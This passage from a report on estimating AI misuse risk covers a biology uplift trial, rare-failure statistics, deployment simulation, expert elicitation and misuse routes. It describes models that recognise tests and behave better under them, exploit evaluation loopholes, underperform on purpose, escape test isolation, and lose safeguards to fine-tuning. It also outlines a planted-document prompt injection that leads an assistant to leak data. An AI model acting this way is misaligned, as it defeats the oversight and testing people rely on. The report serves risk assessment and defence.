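*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of this kind, tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

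The trial lasted eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants got an objective for each task but no protocol, and no training beyond safety and a short course on using language models. They had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

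Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

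After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the results from all five tasks in the trial (the other two were using a pipette and measuring RNA). They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any improvement. Since the team hadn't planned this analysis beforehand, it deserves less weight than the main result. But other measures also favored the AI group, which had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

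The epidemic calculation in the previous section used an invented rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people who could make a virus. A rough calculation from the trial's counts gives a range from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. The trial is therefore some evidence against a 10-point rise, for these models and for people like these volunteers. With the other invented terms unchanged, a rise of 7 points would add about 1.4 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an epidemic, instead of 2 in 10,000. The 1.42 does not apply here because it describes a single task. For completing all three core tasks, the same analysis gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

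The trial provides much less information about other attackers:

- **Experts.** Hong and colleagues looked for signs that AI helped some participants more than others, and found none for reasoning ability, earlier biology experience or earlier use of language models. But they could check this only for cell culture, and everyone in the trial was close to a beginner. They suggest that experts can more easily spot a wrong answer and ask a precise question, which would make AI more useful to them. On the other hand, experts need less help to begin with.
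- **Longer efforts.** The trial stopped after eight weeks. If AI mainly helps people get further along, some of them might have finished in twelve. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, all of which the trial left out.
- **Newer models.** GPT-5 became available to participants only for the last two weeks. No reweighting can correct for this, because nobody in the trial used anything more recent than the models of August 2025.
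- **More skilled users of AI.** About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, although they were doing work in which a beginner might well want to ask what a dish of cells should look like. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial is most useful for correcting the assumption that high scores on biology benchmarks translate directly into success in the lab. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them.

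### No failures in 3,000 tests

Reweighting requires a failure rate for each group, but for the most serious behaviours testers may have seen no failures at all. This doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

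After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests haven't ruled out 10,000. The developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in 10 million conversations. These figures assume that the tests are a random sample of what users will ask.

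Even difficult tests can miss failures that occur in use. OpenAI has a standard test set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares results on this set with failure rates after release. For extremist content, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0% in the tests. In use, their rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses. At GPT-5.4's rate, 10 million responses would include 460 failures. The test results also didn't predict the almost sixfold rise between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

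Chance also matters within a single prompt, because a model can answer it differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%. An attacker can exploit this by repeating a request, but rare harmful answers also appear when many people each ask once. If one answer in a million is harmful, a service that gives a million answers a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

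### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Testers can measure how likely each query is to cause a failure, even if they never see it fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but is much more dangerous than one with a probability of 1 in a billion. Most of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how high the top probabilities will get as the number of queries grows.

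They estimate the elicitation probability of every test query and keep the ten highest. From extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, they expect these to follow a simple pattern. If p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n:

−log(−log p) = a × log n + b

The researchers find the constants a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten worst queries, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

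In an invented example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. As n grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, so one query in 10,000 should exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who ran 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failure, but should expect some users to find queries that fail about once in 60 attempts.

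Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes much less work than sampling thousands of answers and checking whether any would be useful. A smaller test with sampled answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

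An estimate that is off by a factor of ten may still be good enough to judge whether a failure that never appeared in testing is likely to appear in use. Two other limits are more serious. The experiments never went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas going from 1,000 tests to 10 million conversations is a ten-thousandfold increase. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would break this assumption.

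Later work has made it possible to estimate elicitation probabilities from fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and weight each answer to correct for the alteration. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to produce than the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's internals.

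The same researchers asked another language model to reword the harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had a harm probability of 0.02%, but one rewording, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", raised it to 45%. If ordinary rephrasing can change the probability by a factor of 2,000, a test set with only one wording of each request may not reliably predict the harm probability when users choose their own wording.

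In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages, without access to the model's internals. They generate prompts, keep those that produce the worst responses, search for more prompts at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They tested this on responses that are far too long or that repeat themselves, which raise costs but are hardly catastrophic. Their prompts come from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, and changing that procedure changed the estimates substantially. They therefore describe the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use. To estimate that, a developer would still need to know what users will ask, even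 with better methods for rare events.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can get the mix of conversations from its own records. Williams and colleagues took conversations with one OpenAI model, removed the last response from each, had a newer model write a replacement, and used a language model to grade the result. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. The developer doesn't have to define user groups or guess their shares, because a random sample of past conversations already contains them in the right proportions, at least for the previous model.

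*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 without looking at what happened after release. Across this and earlier models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Its predictions of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, although they were usually closer for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

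The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations as well as those of its predecessor. They found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. The change in what users asked would alone have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

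This finding gives some support for reusing last month's user mix, but it covers successive versions of one chatbot. A release that adds new tools or opens a restricted model to the public could change the mix far more. Even without a new release, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks.

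Tests still cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. The minimum detectable rate is higher for misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated, because an automated audit has to detect it first. With about 700,000 responses, and assuming that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times, the team could rule out only new behaviours that occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 300 times in 10 million responses.

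Outside evaluators generally have no access to such records. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Old public data may be good enough for a rough estimate of ordinary misbehaviour, but people who are planning a crime are unlikely to make up much of a group that volunteers its conversations for publication.

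### What usage records reveal about user groups

OpenAI's records have a similar gap. The study left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the programming interface, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had opted out of training on their data. A cautious criminal would probably choose one of these routes, so the hostile share of the remaining conversations could be lower than in the service as a whole. We can't tell from the study how much lower.

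The share of users in distress also matters, because an answer that is harmless to most people could be dangerous to them. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found 3.7 unacceptable responses about self-harm per 100,000, 5.2 about mental health, and 32.1 that encouraged emotional reliance on the model. The simulation had predicted 5.5, 3.1 and 10.6. These figures don't measure how many users are vulnerable. The self-harm figure would be the same if 0.1% of messages came from people at risk and the model failed them 3.7% of the time, or if 1% did and it failed them 0.37% of the time. The first case calls for a better model. In the second, the model is more reliable, but a small decline in its behaviour would affect many more people at risk because they send ten times as many of the messages.

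A developer could separate the two by also counting the conversations in which users show signs of distress. It would need to count people as well as messages, since a hundred bad responses could go to a hundred users or to one. Even then, the count would miss anyone who doesn't mention how they feel. Hostile users are even harder to identify, because a criminal and a network administrator may ask for the same script in the same words.

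When the assessor can't observe the hostile share, they can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. If the developer in the invented case were willing to accept 2,000 harmful answers in 10 million conversations, the hostile share would have to stay below about 0.5%. Deciding whether a share below 0.5% is plausible may be easier than estimating the share, particularly if the developer can restrict who gets access.

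## Adding misuse routes and deployment conditions

Restricting access can lower the hostile share and can also remove whole ways of doing harm. A criminal who can only exchange text with a model can't have it send a thousand emails. To account for this, assessors need to list the routes by which a system could lead to harm and the deployment conditions that make each route easier or harder, such as the tools the model can use.

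Assessors who list misuse routes and deployment conditions from memory will probably list the risks that people already talk about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's safety policy for mentioning no procedure to look for new kinds of risk before a release. For example, a new model that can take in much more text at once may be able to do things that earlier tests didn't cover. The policy requires red-teaming by human experts only once a model has passed a capability threshold, and doesn't explicitly require it to look for unknown risks. Assessors can get some help from existing catalogues. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to MITRE ATLAS, which lists tactics for attacking AI systems.

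### Going through a system aspect by aspect

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the system instead of from known attacks. Their assessors work through a list of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or using software.
- Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for instance in cybersecurity or biology.
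- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act. The list has six: the system's own cybersecurity, the release process, access to tools, control over who gets access, speed and scale, and access to resources.
- Impact domains are the places where harm ends up, among individuals, in society or in the natural world.

Most deployment conditions are affordances. The published list divides capabilities into 32 aspects but has only six affordances, so assessors concerned mainly with deployment will have to add detail themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues expect this, and describe the individual hazards they supply as illustrations.

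For each aspect, the assessors carry out a bottleneck analysis. They hold everything else about the system fixed and ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level. For example, if a hypothetical customer-service model that can only answer questions were given access to all the company's tools, it could pay refunds to anyone with a sympathetic story, even though it was no more capable than before. The assessors consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. A competent model might find a way to meet its targets by refunding people who never complained, while an incompetent one might pay the wrong customer.

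Some harms require a combination of aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. All three together could enable attacks that any two would not. But the list contains 61 aspects, which form 1,830 pairs and almost 36,000 groups of three. The method includes a matrix for checking pairs. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from known or imagined threats.

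### Tracing a biased diagnosis forwards and backwards

The next step is to trace how an aspect could lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, which involves no attacker, a medical AI system makes worse diagnoses for one group of patients. The paper describes how the harm would spread but doesn't give every step, so the table fills in the rest using an invented model that reads heart scans.

| Part of the pathway | In the example |
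|---|---|
| Source aspect | The model classifies heart scans |
| Hazard close to the source | It misses disease more often in women than in men |
| Intermediate steps | A hospital lets the model decide which scans a cardiologist will look at, so nobody looks at the missed cases |
| Propagation (how the problem spreads or grows) | Missed cases add up, other hospitals adopt similar models, and doctors come to rely on them |
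| Hazard close to the harm | Women across the region go without treatment they need |
| Impact domain | Patients' physical health |

Forward chaining starts with the model and works out what could follow. Suppose the hospital sees 500 women with heart disease a year, and the model misses 2 percentage points more of them than the hospital's doctors used to. That is 10 extra missed cases a year, or 400 if 40 hospitals of the same size use similar models. A test could reveal the 2-point difference, but not how many hospitals use such models or whether a cardiologist still looks at the scans.

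In backward chaining, an assessor starts with the harm, here a woman's untreated heart disease, and works out what must have gone wrong. Somebody or something missed the disease, and no later check caught it. She might have gone to a second hospital because she still felt ill. If that hospital uses a similar model, that model may well make the same mistake. An assessor who only worked forward from the first hospital's model could easily overlook this, since the second hospital isn't part of the deployment.

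The assessors then estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it. For misuse, the paper offers a simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

For the heart scans, "misuse" would mean relying on the model without a second check. The final estimate is a broad band rather than a precise figure. The highest band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest lies beyond one in a trillion. Bands avoid false precision but can hide real improvements. For example, a safeguard that reduced a scenario's probability from 40% to 15% would leave it in the highest band.

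Experts who reviewed the method particularly liked the tracing in both directions. But the spreadsheet for applying it was still in early user testing when the paper came out, and the paper doesn't include a completed assessment of a real model, so there is no evidence yet that teams find more routes with the method than without it. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that ready-made categories may lead assessors to overlook anything that doesn't fit them.

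### Environment, threat source and capability

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, use a shorter scheme that describes a threat by its deployment environment (where the model runs and under which constraints), threat source (who or what could trigger the harm) and enabling capability (what the model must be able to do). A threat source can be an attacker, a careless operator or the model itself.

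Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models. "Red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" serve as early warnings by marking threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. No model crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, the lab couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed a yellow line, and said any firmer claim would require detailed threat modelling. The tests measured knowledge and reasoning, which was not enough to establish what an attacker could do with the models. These results cover models available by July 2025. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since updated the report under the same title.

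*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it. Under this framework, a model crosses a threshold when environment, threat source and capability together exceed what resilience can absorb. The framework leaves this to an overall judgement and provides no formula. To use it in a calculation, an assessor would have to translate the dimensions into terms. Roughly, the threat source would determine the number of actors, capability would affect their success rate, the environment would affect both attempts and success, and resilience would affect success and damage.

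### How conditions change the terms

The invented invoice fraud case from the earlier calculation can show how much each condition matters. Without AI, 1,000 fraudsters caused $20 million of harm a year. With AI, 1,200 fraudsters caused $54 million a year, each making 30 attempts with a 3% success rate.

Tools mainly affect the number of attempts. If the model can look up suppliers and send the emails itself, each fraudster might make 90 attempts a year. Expected harm would triple to $162 million, even though the model writes no better than before.

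An assistant's permissions can determine whether a misuse route is possible. Wisakanto and colleagues describe an assistant that adds outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves the document during routine work, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data. If the assistant cannot send data outside the company, this last step fails and the probability of the whole route drops to about zero.

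Access terms affect who can use the model and for how long. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor use, limit the number of requests and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and the developer can't take them back. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor whom an open release reaches at once:

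- ordinary users, who rely on bypass tools that other people have published;
- skilled developers, who can modify a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build software around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to the developer's.

A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it themselves. If 50 teams each had an independent 10% chance of removing the safeguards and publishing the result, the chance that at least one did would be 99.5%. Testing whether ordinary users can remove the safeguards is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will get a model without them. Tse and colleagues still expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying these models takes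 a lot of computing power. The need for computing power would be less of a barrier if somebody hosted the modified model for others.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and co-wrote the framework, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Publishing weights is irreversible, so staging the release lets the developer learn more before doing it, though what it learns about a hosted model may not hold for modified copies.

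### Later changes to the model

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can change both its capability and its safeguards. According to research that Tse and colleagues review, a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the original training data seems to have a longer-lasting effect, but the model can still use such material if somebody supplies it later. Customers can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune on ordinary data.

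Tse and colleagues recommend assessing an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do, rather than by how it behaves at release. This makes sense for catastrophic misuse, where one capable actor may be enough to cause the harm. For invoice fraud it would exaggerate the risk, because most fraudsters won't have access to the best modified version. Hosted models can be modified too, and customers of some have been able to override safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

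Software added around a model can have a similar effect. A model that loses track of a long task may finish it once a program stores its notes and prompts it with the next step. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to the model's training, architecture, tools or method of release.

### Safeguards when other models are available

Suppose the developer of the fraud model adds a safeguard that refuses 80% of the 1,200 fraudsters. If no other AI model is available, the 1,000 established criminals go back to their old methods when refused, and the 200 newcomers give up when refused. In a second case, an older open model that refuses nobody is already available. All 1,200 fraudsters can use it to make 25 attempts each, with a success rate of 2.5%.

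| | Harm without the new model | With the new model, nobody refused | With the new model, 80% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other AI model available | $20 million | $54 million | $26.8 million |
| Older open model available | $37.5 million | $54 million | $40.8 million |

The safeguard removes 80% of the added harm in both rows, but this amounts to $27.2 million when there is no alternative and only $13.2 million when there is one. These figures assume that the fraudsters who get past the safeguard are typical. They may well be the most skilled or persistent, in which case the safeguard would prevent less.

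The older model also makes the new one look safer. Without any refusals, the new model adds $34 million in the first row and $16.5 million in the second, though victims lose $54 million in both. Comparing a model with the available alternatives is the right way to find out what its release changes, and Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations of open models don't do this systematically. But they warn that small increases from successive releases can add up. Here the older model added $17.5 million and the new one adds $16.5 million, so an assessor who looks at only one release at a time will miss the combined $34 million.

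The defences of likely targets affect how often an attack succeeds and how much damage it does. If half of all companies phoned the supplier before paying into a new account, and this always exposed the fraud, the success rate would fall from 3% to 1.5% and the harm from $54 million to $27 million. This assumes the fraudsters keep picking companies at random. If they can tell which companies call, they will avoid those companies, and the success rate will stay near 3% until they run out of companies that don't call.

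### When attackers change routes

Attackers can switch methods as well as targets. Suppose that criminals have three ways of breaking into a company's network. Phishing emails succeed 6% of the time and 50% of attackers use them. Stolen passwords succeed 5% of the time and 40% use them. Attacks on unpatched servers succeed 1% of the time, and the remaining 10% use those. The overall success rate is:

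50% × 6% + 40% × 5% + 10% × 1% = 5.1%

If the company blocks phishing completely, the first product becomes zero and 2.1% remains, assuming everyone who used to send phishing emails keeps sending them and failing. If they all moved to stolen passwords instead, the rate would be 4.6%. If the people attacking servers also switched to passwords, it would be 5%, hardly any lower than before.

| Routes blocked | Attackers keep their old routes | All attackers use the best remaining route |
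|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 6% |
| Phishing | 2.1% | 5% |
| Stolen passwords | 3.1% | 6% |
| Phishing and stolen passwords | 0.1% | 1% |

In the right-hand column, the effect of each safeguard depends on the others. Blocking phishing alone lowers the rate by 1 percentage point and blocking stolen passwords alone doesn't change it, but blocking both lowers it by 5 points. An assessor who judged each safeguard separately might reject the password measure as useless, although it lowers the rate by another 4 points once phishing is blocked.

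Fixed shares can also hide the effect of a new model. The server route rarely works, so few attackers use it. If AI raised the route's success rate from 1% to 8%, a calculation with the old shares would give an overall success rate of 5.8%. Attackers who noticed the improvement would switch to servers and succeed 8% of the time. The old shares record what attackers preferred before the model existed, so they are least reliable for the routes the model changes most.

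Real attackers will usually fall between the two columns. Switching routes takes time, money and skills, so an amateur who has bought a phishing kit may give up when it stops working, but a state intelligence service with months to spare probably won't. Without evidence on how attackers respond, an assessor can calculate both columns and check whether they lead to different decisions. For skilled attackers with a strong motive, the right-hand column seems the safer default. Its figures can still be too low, because they include only the routes that the assessors have listed.

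### Differences between the test and the deployment

The success rates in such a calculation may be wrong even if the assessors have the routes and conditions right. One reason is under-elicitation, where testing fails to bring out everything a model can do. The testers may have used a poor prompt, given the model too little time or left out a tool that its users will have. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks, other capability evaluations and red-teaming can only show the minimum a model can do. They expect under-elicitation to be the norm, since testers often can't tell whether they have reached a model's limit.

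Under-elicitation weakens arguments from inability, in which assessors give a route a low probability because the model lacks a skill that the route requires. Wisakanto and colleagues allow such arguments if there is evidence that the skill is missing. A failed test is only good evidence if the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers modify the model themselves, for example by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, to get a better idea of the worst case. This narrows the gap between testers and attackers, but an attacker with better data could still get more out of the model. Under-elicitation can also make several steps of the same route look harder than they are at the same time, which a later section covers.

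Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, is a clear case of a model exploiting loopholes, but it doesn't show how often a model recognises a test or how much its behaviour changes when it does.

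Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks when it believes they are real and in 0.1% when it believes they are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.48%. In deployment, where it mistakes perhaps 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate will be 1.9%, about four times as high. If a later version recognises 99% of tests but is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to about 0.12%. The developer would see what looks like a large improvement in safety, even though the model would misbehave just as often in deployment.

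Running more tests of the same kind won't correct this, because the 3/n bound only holds if the tests resemble real use. More realistic tests should help, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations, although the simulated software in those replays still differed from the real environment. Separate tests for deliberate underperformance, such as the one in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 assessment, have the same problem, because a model able to underperform strategically might also recognise them.

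### When isolation fails

Testers usually limit the danger of an evaluation by isolating the model from the outside world. That isolation failed in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Anyone who had assumed it would hold would have estimated the chance of OpenAI's evaluation harming an outside company at about zero, however skilled the models were.

A better calculation includes the chance that the condition fails:

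P(harm) = P(isolation holds) × P(harm if it holds) + P(isolation fails) × P(harm if it fails)

If an assessor believes that isolation is 99% reliable and that a failure would lead to serious harm one time in ten, the estimated probability of serious harm is 0.1%. The simpler calculation gives zero because it leaves out the possibility that isolation fails. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to write down such assumptions, the reasons for them and how much the result would change if they were wrong.

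The 99% can't stay the same from one model to the next, either. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system may discover unknown ways to fail. By OpenAI's account, the models in the July incident did so, which means a model could use the skill being tested to escape its isolation. An assessor who doubles the estimate of a model's hacking ability should also lower the estimate of how well the test environment will contain that model.

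## Obtaining values from experts where nothing was measured

The 99% in the isolation example was an assessor's guess, as are most values that no test can supply. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for asking specialists for such guesses and how unsure they are of them. The answers are still judgements, but the specialists all answer the same question and write down reasons that others can dispute.

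Other industries use expert estimates on a large scale. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions an assessment of five US nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of values over several years. SaferAI's two panels on AI-assisted hacking had at most nine members each, so one person's view could change the result substantially.

### The IDEA protocol

Many elicitation procedures descend from the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts make estimates separately, a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers until these settle. SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA, which has four steps:

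1. **Investigate.** Each expert reads the evidence, makes a first estimate alone and writes down the reasons for it.
2. **Discuss.** The experts look at one another's estimates and argue about them. They try to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

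For each question in the IDEA protocol, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The protocol's designers let experts choose their own limits because they believe this reduces overconfidence.

Suppose two experts both expect AI to attract between 20 and 80 new ransomware gangs, with a best guess of 40. One is 90% confident in this range and the other only 60%. The second expert sees a 40% chance that the truth lies outside the range, so the organisers can't treat the two answers as equal. Murray and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each expert's answers, with a wider curve for the less confident expert. The curve describes uncertainty about the yearly average, not variation from year to year. An expert could be sure that the average is 40 and still expect 20 gangs in one year and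 70 in another.

### How a test result enters the question

To connect a benchmark to a risk model, SaferAI asks experts about a hypothetical AI model. It typically names a coding task and asks how likely a crime group with full access to the AI model would be to develop a certain kind of malware if that task were the hardest the model could solve. A model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts should consider what general ability the task implies, not only whether criminals would need that particular skill.

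The experts answer the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The organisers can then draw a line through the answers and read off a value for any real model without consulting the experts again. The line also depends on what the experts assumed about attackers and defenders, so if companies improve their defences, it will be out of date even for a model whose score hasn't changed.

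Getting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. SaferAI wanted estimates for ten factors in its ransomware model, at five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore had to give four numbers for each of 50 questions, then answer them all again after the discussion. To save time, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single step of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., March 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop about a crime group that has used targeted phishing to get into a large American company. The experts estimated the chance that the group would then create and deploy malware successfully. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% without AI.

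The team invited twenty experts in cybersecurity and AI from government, research laboratories, universities and think tanks. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two left halfway through. The team split the participants into Groups A and B and gave them 15 minutes for each of five Cybench tasks: seven and a half to read the task and make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The team later excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The published results for the three hardest tasks include only five sets of answers, three from Group A and two from Group B.

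The table gives the average of the published second estimates in each group.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Exploit a memory error in a network program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Get around a filter on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Escape from a restricted Python environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
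| Get past a web firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The groups nearly agreed about the easiest task. For the hardest, Group A thought AI would add 47 percentage points to the baseline and Group B only 13. The average of all five answers is 58%, although nobody gave an answer between 38% and 70%.

Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the tasks were isolated puzzles, unlike real malware, which has to deal with many connected problems at once. They also thought few criminals know how to use a language model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't settle the matter, because the experts disagree about what the puzzles show. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies.

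The discussions may have widened the disagreement between the groups. For the fourth task, the first estimates ranged from 40% to 60% in Group A and from 32% to 35% in Group B. After the discussion, Group A's ranged from 55% to 60% and both members of Group B said 33%. Estimates converged within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If there had been only one group, its agreement could easily have been mistaken for certainty.

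Some of the spread also came from the wording. Participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the gang had, and how well it could use AI. They made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task once or every time, and the later "nine times out of ten" definition clears this up. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate for each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

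The pilot's overall estimate was that AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. With so few experts, the first range is best read as a small increase and the second as a large increase, though possibly a small one.

### Nine experts on ransomware

The later study, whose results went into SaferAI's cyber risk models, covered every term of the ransomware calculation. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on the questions in their own time over two rounds and met online in between. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion.

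The experts disagreed far more about quantities (the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage) than about the probability that each step of an attack would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imaginary AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

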